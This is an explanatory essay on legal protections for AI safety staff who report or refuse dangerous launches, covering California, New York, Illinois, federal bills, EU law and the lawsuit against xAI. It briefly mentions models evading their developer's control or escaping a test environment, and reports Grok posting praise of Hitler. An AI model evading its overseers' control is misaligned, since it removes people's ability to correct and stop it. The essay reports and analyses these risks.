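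The rules of proof also make it harder for a company to disguise retaliation as an ordinary dismissal. According to a law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, the California Supreme Court settled in 2022 that employees may use a favourable two-step test. The employee must first show that her report or refusal probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Since 2024 California has also presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected conduct, for example by dismissing her in a reorganisation announced the week after launch. The employer can rebut this presumption.

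### Reports made as part of the job

Because safety staff report dangers as part of their job, some courts may not protect them from retaliation for doing so. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled against a personnel director whom a clothing retailer had fired after she warned it about unpaid overtime. Monitoring compliance with the wage laws was her job, so the judges decided she had not stepped outside her role to assert rights against the company. Under the same reasoning, a salesman at an AI developer would have more protection for reporting a suppressed test than the evaluator who ran it.

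California closed this gap in its general statute, effective 2014. Section 1102.5 now protects disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting AI whistleblower laws, recommends that all such laws include similar wording, because other states are inconsistent about disclosures made as part of the job, which lawyers call duty speech.

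SB 53's own whistleblower section does not expressly protect reports that employees make as part of their job. A developer could argue that the legislature knew how to protect such reports and chose not to, but a court would probably reject that argument. The section protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address serious AI risks, and it covers what they tell their own superiors. It would protect almost nothing if it excluded reports made in the course of their work.

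Even where the law is clear, it can be hard to establish why an evaluator was dismissed. Unlike a salesman who reports a danger, she reports it in the work she is judged on. The company can say it dismissed her because the report was late, alarmist or badly reasoned, and it can point to the thirty critical reports she wrote earlier without being punished. The demanding standard of proof makes this defense harder for the company, but a dispute about retaliation could easily become one about the quality of her science.

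### What SB 53 adds

Before SB 53, California's whistleblower statute did not protect employees who reported a grave danger that broke no law. The act's text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects some staff who report such dangers. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists January 1, 2026 as the date the act took effect, and the act was still in force in December.

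The protection applies to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The head of evaluations plainly qualifies, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that how far the definition extends is unclear. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, so a broad reading would cover anyone working on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the people assigned to catastrophic risk.

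She must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The other is that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

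1. by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
3. by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some obvious dangers. If a criminal gang directs a model to shut down a hospital network and sixty patients die, the danger doesn't qualify because the attack had human oversight. Excellent instructions for conventional bombs wouldn't qualify either. LawAI also objects that an expected 49 deaths would fall short, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might too. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold.

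It is less clear how probable the harm must be. An evaluator could reasonably call the 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe in the earlier example a substantial danger, given the number of lives at stake. The company's lawyers would say that a 0.05% chance is too low to be substantial. No published ruling appears to have settled the question.

SB 53 also limits whom she can tell to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue. The list omits the press and the Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports to that office. If she reports a suspected violation to the office, section 1102.5 should cover her because the office is a government agency. But if she reports a danger that breaks no law, she seems to have no protection, even though the office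 must accept incident reports from the public. This looks like a drafting oversight, and a careful lawyer would send her to the Attorney General instead.

Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give a covered employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. They must also share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the employee accuses an officer, the company need not share the report with that officer. This only partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy on complaints about the chief executive, because the act doesn't forbid showing the report to the accused officer.

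If the company retaliates, she can sue under the same two-step test of proof, and the court may award her attorney's fees. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Since a lawsuit can take years, the injunction may be the most useful part of the act, but it does not let her delay the launch.

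A protected report may also produce no action. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 doesn't require developers to alert the state to every catastrophic danger they discover, so California depends heavily on employees reporting such dangers voluntarily. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employees' reports is due from January 1, 2027. Until then, there is little public evidence on whether anyone has used the protection.

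### How a safety framework can make an order unlawful

An order to skip a safety test normally breaks no law, but SB 53 can make it unlawful. The act requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. Failing to comply carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Breaking a promise in the framework therefore violates a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in such a violation.

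Suppose the company's framework promises a trial with novices before each release, but the chief executive adopts the shortened plan of three tests, which omits that trial. Releasing the model without it would violate SB 53, even though California law doesn't specifically require novice trials. The head of evaluations could refuse to help with the release. A software engineer who isn't a covered employee could also refuse, because section 1102.5 protects all employees.

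The protection depends on what the developer has promised. At OpenAI, an order to proceed against the Safety Advisory Group's advice breaks no commitment, and Anthropic's policy has no list of compulsory tests. SB 53 makes this worse in one respect, because each specific promise now exposes a developer to penalties and gives its staff another ground for refusing orders. A developer that wants to keep its discretion therefore has good reason to promise only "appropriate evaluations".

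A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A chief executive could therefore amend the framework, order the shortened plan the next day and tell the public after the launch. A court might hold the company to the published version in the meantime, but the act doesn't clearly require this.

The act covers frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies disclose their totals, so outsiders may not know which ones are covered. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The true number was probably higher and has probably grown since.

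### Contractors, honest mistakes and the cost of retaliation

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers independent contractors, whom developers often hire as red-teamers to attack their models in search of weaknesses. LawAI rightly regards this as a serious limitation, but the label on a contract doesn't determine whether a worker is an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can prove otherwise, with exceptions for some professional services. Section 1102.5 also treats certain companies as employers of workers supplied by a staffing agency. A red-teamer who has worked full-time at a developer for a year through an agency may therefore have a good claim. A researcher at an independent testing organisation has a much weaker claim because she works for someone else and the developer can stop giving her organisation access.

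SB 53 sets a lower standard for using its anonymous reporting channel than for protection against retaliation, which can leave staff who make honest mistakes unprotected. An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause". A junior evaluator might sincerely misread a noisy virology result, in a way that a competent colleague would not, and report it anonymously. She has used the channel properly, but if the company identifies and dismisses her, SB 53 gives her no claim. Inexperienced staff are the most likely to make such a mistake, and anonymity is most valuable to them.

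Trade secrets complicate reports by staff at every level. Section 1102.5 doesn't prevent an employer from acting against someone who breaches trade secret confidentiality. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. But an evaluator who sends the Attorney General trade-secret test results showing a danger that breaks no law would be outside the federal immunity. She should include only the technical detail needed to make the danger clear.

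The penalties a company faces for retaliation are very small. Section 1102.5 sets a maximum of $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so the maximum is slightly less than one week's pay. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million cover false statements, missing reports and violations of a developer's own framework, but not retaliation against the person who exposes them.

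An employee who wins her case can recover damages in addition to the penalty. But between 44% and 57% of that median pay is equity, much of which vests over several years, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on recovering unvested equity as thin and contested. A senior employee might therefore win and still not recover most of what the dismissal cost her.

### Lawful but dangerous orders

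The hardest case is a company that cuts safety tests it never promised to run. Its head of evaluations believes that releasing the model could help someone start an epidemic. If her belief is reasonable, California's SB 53 lets her tell the Attorney General, but it has no clause on refusal. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code doesn't protect her if she refuses either, because the release would not violate any law or regulation.

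She could try a *Tameny* claim. In SB 53 the legislature declared that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, and her lawyer could argue that this is a public policy and that the company violated it. This is a weak basis for a lawsuit because the declaration creates no duty and the legislature chose to regulate mainly through disclosure.

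A safety employee could therefore warn the Attorney General that a model might kill thousands of people, and the company could order her to prepare its release the next day. If she refused, the company could dismiss her for insubordination, provided it could prove that it would have done so without the report. California protects workers who refuse certain hazardous tasks, but only when the task would violate workplace safety standards and endanger the employee or her colleagues, and the people most at risk from an AI model are usually outside the workplace.

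Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses, objects to or refuses to take part in a practice that she reasonably believes either violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An evaluator in a New York office could therefore refuse the shortened plan, even if it was lawful, if she reasonably believed it posed such a danger. She would not need to predict fifty deaths. The statute also covers many independent contractors. Although it was not written for AI, it gives safety staff a better right to refuse than SB 53 does.

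New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not appear to contain a whistleblower section. The state had enacted it by December 2026, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Violations of the act will then count as violations of law under section 740, the state's general whistleblower statute, so employees will have much of the protection that a special section would have given them.

Illinois falls between the two. Its general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report in good faith what they believe is a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. LawAI prefers this standard to SB 53's list of threats. The act also protects refusal, but only when the employee believes in good faith that taking part would violate the law. An Illinois evaluator who was honestly mistaken about the law would therefore be safer refusing than one in California, but the act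 would not protect her for refusing a lawful order merely because it was dangerous. Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, by the end of 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether that law adds any protection for staff, so they are safer relying on the general act.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, but Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. On May 15, 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, to add AI to these industries. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. In June 2026, an unofficial tracker, wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still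 listed the referral as the Senate bill's latest action. The bill does not appear to have advanced by December, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

The bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the industry. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal the technology, and certain dangers to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to foresee a particular number of deaths to report such a danger. They could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or a supervisor. An employer could not force an employee into private arbitration before she brought her case, and an employee who won would get her job back, double back pay and compensation.

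Gitau and colleagues, writing for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but find several weaknesses. The worst for safety staff is probably that the definition of a reportable danger requires the employer to have *failed to appropriately respond* to it. If the head of evaluations reported the shortened plan, the company could answer that it had responded appropriately by running three tests and consulting a biologist. To show that the law protected her, she would then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

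The bill also covers only violations of federal law. Breaking a promise in a safety framework violates SB 53, a state law, so reporting it would not by itself bring federal protection. Researchers at outside testing organisations remain uncovered when the developer neither employs nor pays them. Such definitions can matter a great deal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at listed companies, but Senators Patrick Leahy and Grassley complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

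### Adding a right to refuse

The bill has no clause protecting refusal. An employee who explained her refusal to a supervisor would have some protection, because the explanation could count as a report. But the company could say that it dismissed her for not doing the work rather than for complaining. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which might not be hard if she had refused a direct order in writing.

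In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues proposed an amendment that would forbid retaliation against a person for refusing a directive that she *reasonably believes* would require her to violate a federal law, rule or regulation, or a state one related to AI. They modeled it on 5 U.S.C. 2302, which protects federal civil servants who refuse an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". The proposal is broader because it would also protect someone whose belief is reasonable but mistaken.

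The history of the federal clause shows how literally judges may read such wording. It originally covered only orders to violate "a law". Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, said he had lost some of his duties after refusing to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor. He believed that doing so would breach the government's purchasing regulations. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that a regulation was not a "law" under the clause. Congress added rules and regulations to the clause the following year.

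The proposed amendment may have a similar flaw. It protects someone if a directive would require her *to violate* the law herself. That works for civil servants, because many federal rules bind them personally, but the obligations in SB 53 bind the developer. If the chief executive orders an evaluator to skip a test promised in the framework, the company commits the violation, and the evaluator arguably does not. A developer could use this reading to deny protection in the cases the amendment is meant to cover. California's wording avoids the problem because it covers refusal "to participate in an activity that would result in a violation". A better federal clause would combine that phrase with the "reasonably believes" standard, though it still would not protect anyone who refused a dangerous but lawful directive.

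Gitau and colleagues would also strengthen the bill's penalties and remedies. They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $200 million for a developer earning $20 billion. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison. The bill would explicitly include equity in back pay and protect foreign staff whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer. It would also protect employees who went public after internal and official channels had failed. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, who worked on the proposal, declined to recommend this last protection in their own guide the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Their disagreement with the proposal suggests that this change is the least likely to pass Congress.

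### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

A second federal proposal may already have contained a right to refuse. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. Section 113 largely repeats the protections of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it also covers "protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b). Paragraph (9) contains civil servants' right to refuse an unlawful order. Paragraph (8) covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and sets no condition about the employer's response.

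On the most natural reading, the draft therefore protects an AI employee who refuses a supervisor's unlawful order. It covers carrying out such conduct "with respect to" a person with supervisory authority, a phrase that fits a refusal well. A company would reply that Congress wrote those paragraphs for government personnel and that a private evaluator cannot claim rights through a cross-reference to them. It could add that paragraph (9), like the proposed amendment, concerns orders requiring the individual to violate the law. If the sponsors wanted staff to have this right, they should have stated it explicitly.

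The federal statute also has a special rule for civil servants whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. They must show that a manager acted in reprisal for the disclosure, which is harder than showing that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The draft doesn't refer to that rule, but a court that looked to civil service law to interpret the borrowed paragraphs might apply something like it to evaluators. This is another reason to expressly protect reports made as part of the job.

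On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's provisions on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They left out section 113 and added no other whistleblower protection. The omission is strange because the bill would create a confidential way for members of the public, including employees, to report incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A warning about a danger that breaks no law could therefore have consequences that it lacks under SB 53, but the person who gave it would have no new protection. Neither the draft nor the bill appears to have become law by December 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3.

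The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. In California this would probably end the state-law duty to comply with a published framework, and it is uncertain whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive without the rules it refers to. General employment laws would remain, including Section 1102.5, which covers violations of both federal and state statutes. An employee in California could therefore still refuse an order that broke the new federal rules.

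Employees in Texas would have less protection. The state has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, and since *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), its courts have protected at-will employees only when they were fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. In that case, a deckhand said his employer fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water illegally. A company that broke a promise in its safety framework would normally face a civil penalty rather than a criminal one, so a Texan evaluator could lose her job for refusing to help break the promise.

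## European Union law on AI staff and protected officers

An evaluator employed in the European Union can report a dangerous shortcut to a regulator with less legal risk than her colleagues in California or Texas. But EU law doesn't require her to report it, and the main statute doesn't protect her if she refuses to take part without reporting it. EU privacy law gives stronger protection to one employee, the data protection officer. A company may not tell this officer how to do the job or punish the officer for doing it.

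### Whom and what the Whistleblower Directive covers

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the AI Act and to the people who make them. The details are in the directive itself, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019).

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It therefore covers a freelance red-teamer, whom SB 53 leaves out, and a researcher at a testing firm that the developer hires. It also protects the firm itself and forbids ending a contract for services early in retaliation, so a developer couldn't lawfully do this to a testing firm because one of its researchers had reported a breach.

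A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She can also report attempts to conceal a breach, or a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to.

Suppose the head of evaluations works in Munich, and the chief executive cuts her plan from five biological tests to three. In California, this breaks no law unless the company had promised the missing tests. But the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and she could argue that three tests fall short of that. Because this standard is vague, a breach is hard to prove, but it is easier for her to have reasonable grounds to report one. She would keep her protection if her view was reasonable, even if the company's biologist disagreed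 and a court eventually sided with him.

It is less clear whether an employee could report a danger from a model that the company uses only internally. The AI Act, as archived by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch say in a guide for whistleblowers that it is uncertain whether risks arising solely from internal deployment would qualify. An employee who feared that an unreleased model would escape its test environment might therefore have no breach to report under the Act.

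The Directive doesn't mention refusal. It defines retaliation as a response to a report or a public disclosure, so an evaluator who refuses an order should also report her reasons. She should use the company's official channel, because the company could argue that a note to her manager was not a report under the Directive's procedures. National employment law may give her a separate defence, as in Germany, where employees don't have to obey unlawful instructions.

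### Reporting channels and public disclosure

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge reports within seven days, follow up on them, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Member states must designate authorities to receive external reports, which must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. States should encourage people to report internally first but can't make this a condition of protection, so the head of evaluations could report directly to a regulator.

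None of these deadlines would help her much with a launch a week away. She might therefore consider going public, which the Directive protects in three situations:

1. she has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
2. she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
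3. she has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

The second situation is the most relevant to her, and its conditions are much easier to meet than De George's. She doesn't have to go to the board first or show that publicity will prevent the harm. An epidemic is irreversible, and the words "may constitute" suggest that she need not be sure of the danger. But a court might not consider a 1 in 2,000 chance an imminent danger, and she would find out only after giving the interview.

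Even then, she could publish only what she reasonably believed was necessary to reveal the breach. She could say that two tests never ran, but she probably couldn't publish the model's instructions for growing a pathogen. Within that limit, the Directive overrides confidentiality agreements and protects her from liability for disclosing trade secrets. An employment contract can't waive these rights or require private arbitration instead.

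### The reversed burden of proof

A dismissed employee has to prove only that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The European presumption has no time limit, so it also helps an employee whose manager waits a year before giving her a bad appraisal. California's presumption covers only the first 90 days after a report.

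The company can still defend itself by criticising her work, as in California, but it has to produce the evidence, which is fairer because the company holds the appraisals and emails. The Directive also requires states to offer interim remedies where appropriate, and to penalise employers who retaliate and people who knowingly report false information.

### What changed on August 2, 2026

The Directive has explicitly covered reports of AI Act infringements since August 2, 2026. Before then, an employee had to connect her concern to an area already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. This argument was plausible, but relying on it could have put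 an employee's job at risk. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission held that the protection would not apply automatically until August. Someone who reported in June and lost her job in September might still have to argue about whether the date of the report or the dismissal determines her protection.

The change also depends on national law, because a directive sets out what member states must legislate, and an employee normally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) came just in time, adding AI Act violations to its whistleblower statute from July 29. Koivula and Koch warned that other states might lag behind. In a country that has not updated a narrow statute, an employee would have to persuade a court to read Article 87 into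 it, or rely on the older categories.

The AI Act's obligations start on different dates. Those for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed many obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or later (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company that ignores an obligation before it applies is not in breach, so an employee who reports the company for this may have no protection under Article 87.

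### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Commission's separate complaints form requires a name and contact details, so an evaluator who wants to remain anonymous would need to use the whistleblower tool.

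According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI praises the design but adds that it can't verify these protections in practice. It also advised on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent.

The AI Office seems a better place than a national authority to report a missing test. The Commission, not national authorities, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection, but the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as other external reporters. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand information and access to models, which it could not do when its reporting channel opened.

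Staff in California can use the channel, but the Directive normally doesn't protect them, because protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on where the company sells its models. The AI Act binds an American developer that offers a model in Europe, so its head of evaluations in San Francisco could report a breach to Brussels and still have no European remedy if the company fired her. California's section 1102.5 probably wouldn't help either, because it covers violations of state and federal law, not EU law. AIWI suggests some American staff could get protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company had misled shareholders. The others would have to rely on anonymity, which is hard to keep if, for example, only four people knew that tests had been cancelled.

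### What the Code of Practice says about responsibility

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to telling developers how to organise their safety staff. The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, asks signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

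- oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by executives who run risky activities such as research or product development;
- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run those activities; and
- assurance, such as internal audit, which tells the board whether the process is adequate.

The board and senior management must ensure that these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. An evaluator who lacks the computing power for a test could cite this commitment, although its wording is vague.

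The chapter also asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and hostile treatment. This is usefully broader than the Directive, because the worker can report a risk without identifying a breach. It is also much weaker, because the chapter lists non-retaliation, like the freedom to challenge risk decisions, only as an example of a healthy culture, so a company could argue that it had promoted one by other means.

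In August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission (2025) warned that its list might not show every signatory immediately, and the list may have changed since.

The Code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it considers commitments under the Code when setting the fine. Departing from the Code could be good evidence of an infringement, but is not itself one. None of this gives an evaluator a right to sue her employer for breaking the Code.

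### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These organisations include public authorities and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. The officer informs and advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies and deals with the regulator. Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer in data protection matters in good time, provide the necessary resources and have the officer report directly to the highest level of management. It also bars the organisation from instructing the officer on how to carry out the tasks, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them.

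Suppose a developer wants to train a model on users' medical conversations, and its data protection officer concludes that this would be illegal. The chief executive can't order her to change her conclusion or dismiss her for it. He can still go ahead despite her advice, because the GDPR makes the developer responsible for complying and so leaves the decision to the developer. If the developer's own assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before it starts, and the regulator can forbid the processing.

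European regulators' guidelines on data protection officers recommend that a company record its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice and let her put her dissent to top management. The GDPR itself requires neither. The guidelines also say that the officer is not personally responsible if the company breaks the law. She must perform certain tasks, but the company pays any fines, so this is only partly a personal duty.

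### Leistritz and X-FAB Dresden

Two German disputes show the extent of a data protection officer's independence. A lawyer who led the legal team at Leistritz, an industrial company, became its data protection officer in February 2018. In July the company gave her notice, saying that it was restructuring and would outsource both legal advice and data protection. When a company is required to appoint a data protection officer, German law allows it to dismiss that officer only for just cause. The lower courts held that the restructuring was not just cause.

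In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country may give officers this extra protection, even against dismissals unrelated to how they perform their tasks. The GDPR itself forbids only dismissals connected with those tasks. An officer in a country without a rule like Germany's could therefore lose her job in a genuine reorganisation, and if the reorganisation was a pretext, she would have to show that her dismissal was a punishment. The Court also ruled that national law may not require a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the work.

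The second case, *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), concerned a man who was both data protection officer and chair of the works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as officer, arguing that the two posts conflicted. The Court again accepted the German just-cause rule, but it held that an officer may not have other duties that involve deciding the purposes and means of processing personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. The Court left the German courts to assess the facts, and the Federal Labour Court upheld the removal later that year.

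### An equivalent officer for AI safety

Copying this post would help most with dangerous but lawful directives. The Whistleblower Directive protects the head of evaluations when she reports a breach, whereas an equivalent of Article 38 would protect her for giving her professional opinion, even if no one had broken a rule. The chief executive couldn't order her to change "could not rule out" to "found no evidence", or dismiss her for advising against the launch. A right to resources would also give her grounds to object if he cut her testing time.

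Under a law modelled on the GDPR, an executive could still overrule the safety officer without giving reasons and launch the model the same afternoon. The officer would report to the highest level of management, which might mean the chief executive, so a law for AI developers should name the board instead. It should also protect the officer's team, including the junior evaluator who keeps the test log, because Article 38 of the GDPR protects only the officer.

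The *X-FAB* reasoning would also limit who could hold the post. An executive who helps decide what to train or release would be monitoring their own decisions, so Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments, would probably not qualify. A veto could create the same problem for the new officer, who would share responsibility for every release she allowed. A legislature could avoid this by leaving the veto with a regulator, as the GDPR does, but the regulator would then need to hear the officer's objection before the launch.

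## Staff who objected at xAI and OpenAI

American law does not require AI developers to appoint a protected officer of this kind, so staff object at their own risk. Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI for firing him after he pressed for safety measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Some OpenAI employees wanted to alert the police to a user who later carried out a mass shooting. Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from one party to a lawsuit or from anonymous sources.

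### Devin Kim's allegations against xAI

Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an engineer in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built the software that the company used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he reported to co-founder Jimmy Ba. He moved to the safety team full-time only in July 2025, and Ba fired him that September. This account comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California court on June 9. SpaceX is a defendant because it acquired xAI in February 2026.

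Kim alleges that he began asking for safety measures long before he joined the safety team. In December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, he complained that safety work had too few resources. The next month he warned that Grok, the company's chatbot, could give usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed strengthening evaluations of biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and sent the legal department a report on it in August.

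According to Kim, Ba called AI safety "useless" and resisted guardrails that Kim and others had recommended for Grok 4. On July 8, 2025, the day before Musk announced Grok 4, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". This is the best-documented event in the complaint because the posts were public, but it doesn't show that Kim's measures would have prevented them. Kim himself says the immediate cause was clumsy instructions that xAI had given Grok to counter a perceived bias. Stronger biological tests would not have caught that problem, although a careful test of the new instructions might have.

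Kim's case relies heavily on the claim that Musk agreed with him. He alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and carry out appropriate safety testing, and that Ba disregarded these directives. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene. On September 12, Kim briefed Musk on the bias study. Musk told him that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models, and that Ba couldn't.

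The following Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. According to Kim, Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal when the two argued again. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders that week. Kim wrote to Musk to ask for his job back but got no reply.

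The account has some weak points. Kim's lawyers quote no written order from Musk, and Musk's silence after the dismissal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ba was defying him. Hendrycks is probably the most important witness, but he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had named Kim its president the week before the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A lawyer for xAI would surely mention this. But xAI will need a good explanation for why Ba fired Kim on the next working day after he briefed Musk.

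xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal. No formal answer from the companies and no ruling appears to have become public since, so Kim's account remains untested.

### The law behind Kim's claims

Kim makes five legal claims. The first is retaliation for reporting suspected violations, under section 1102.5(b) of California's Labor Code, and the second relies on a related provision. The third is wrongful discharge, the kind of claim the court allowed in Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield. The fourth is unfair competition. In the fifth, Kim alleges that xAI broke an implied promise of good faith by firing him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

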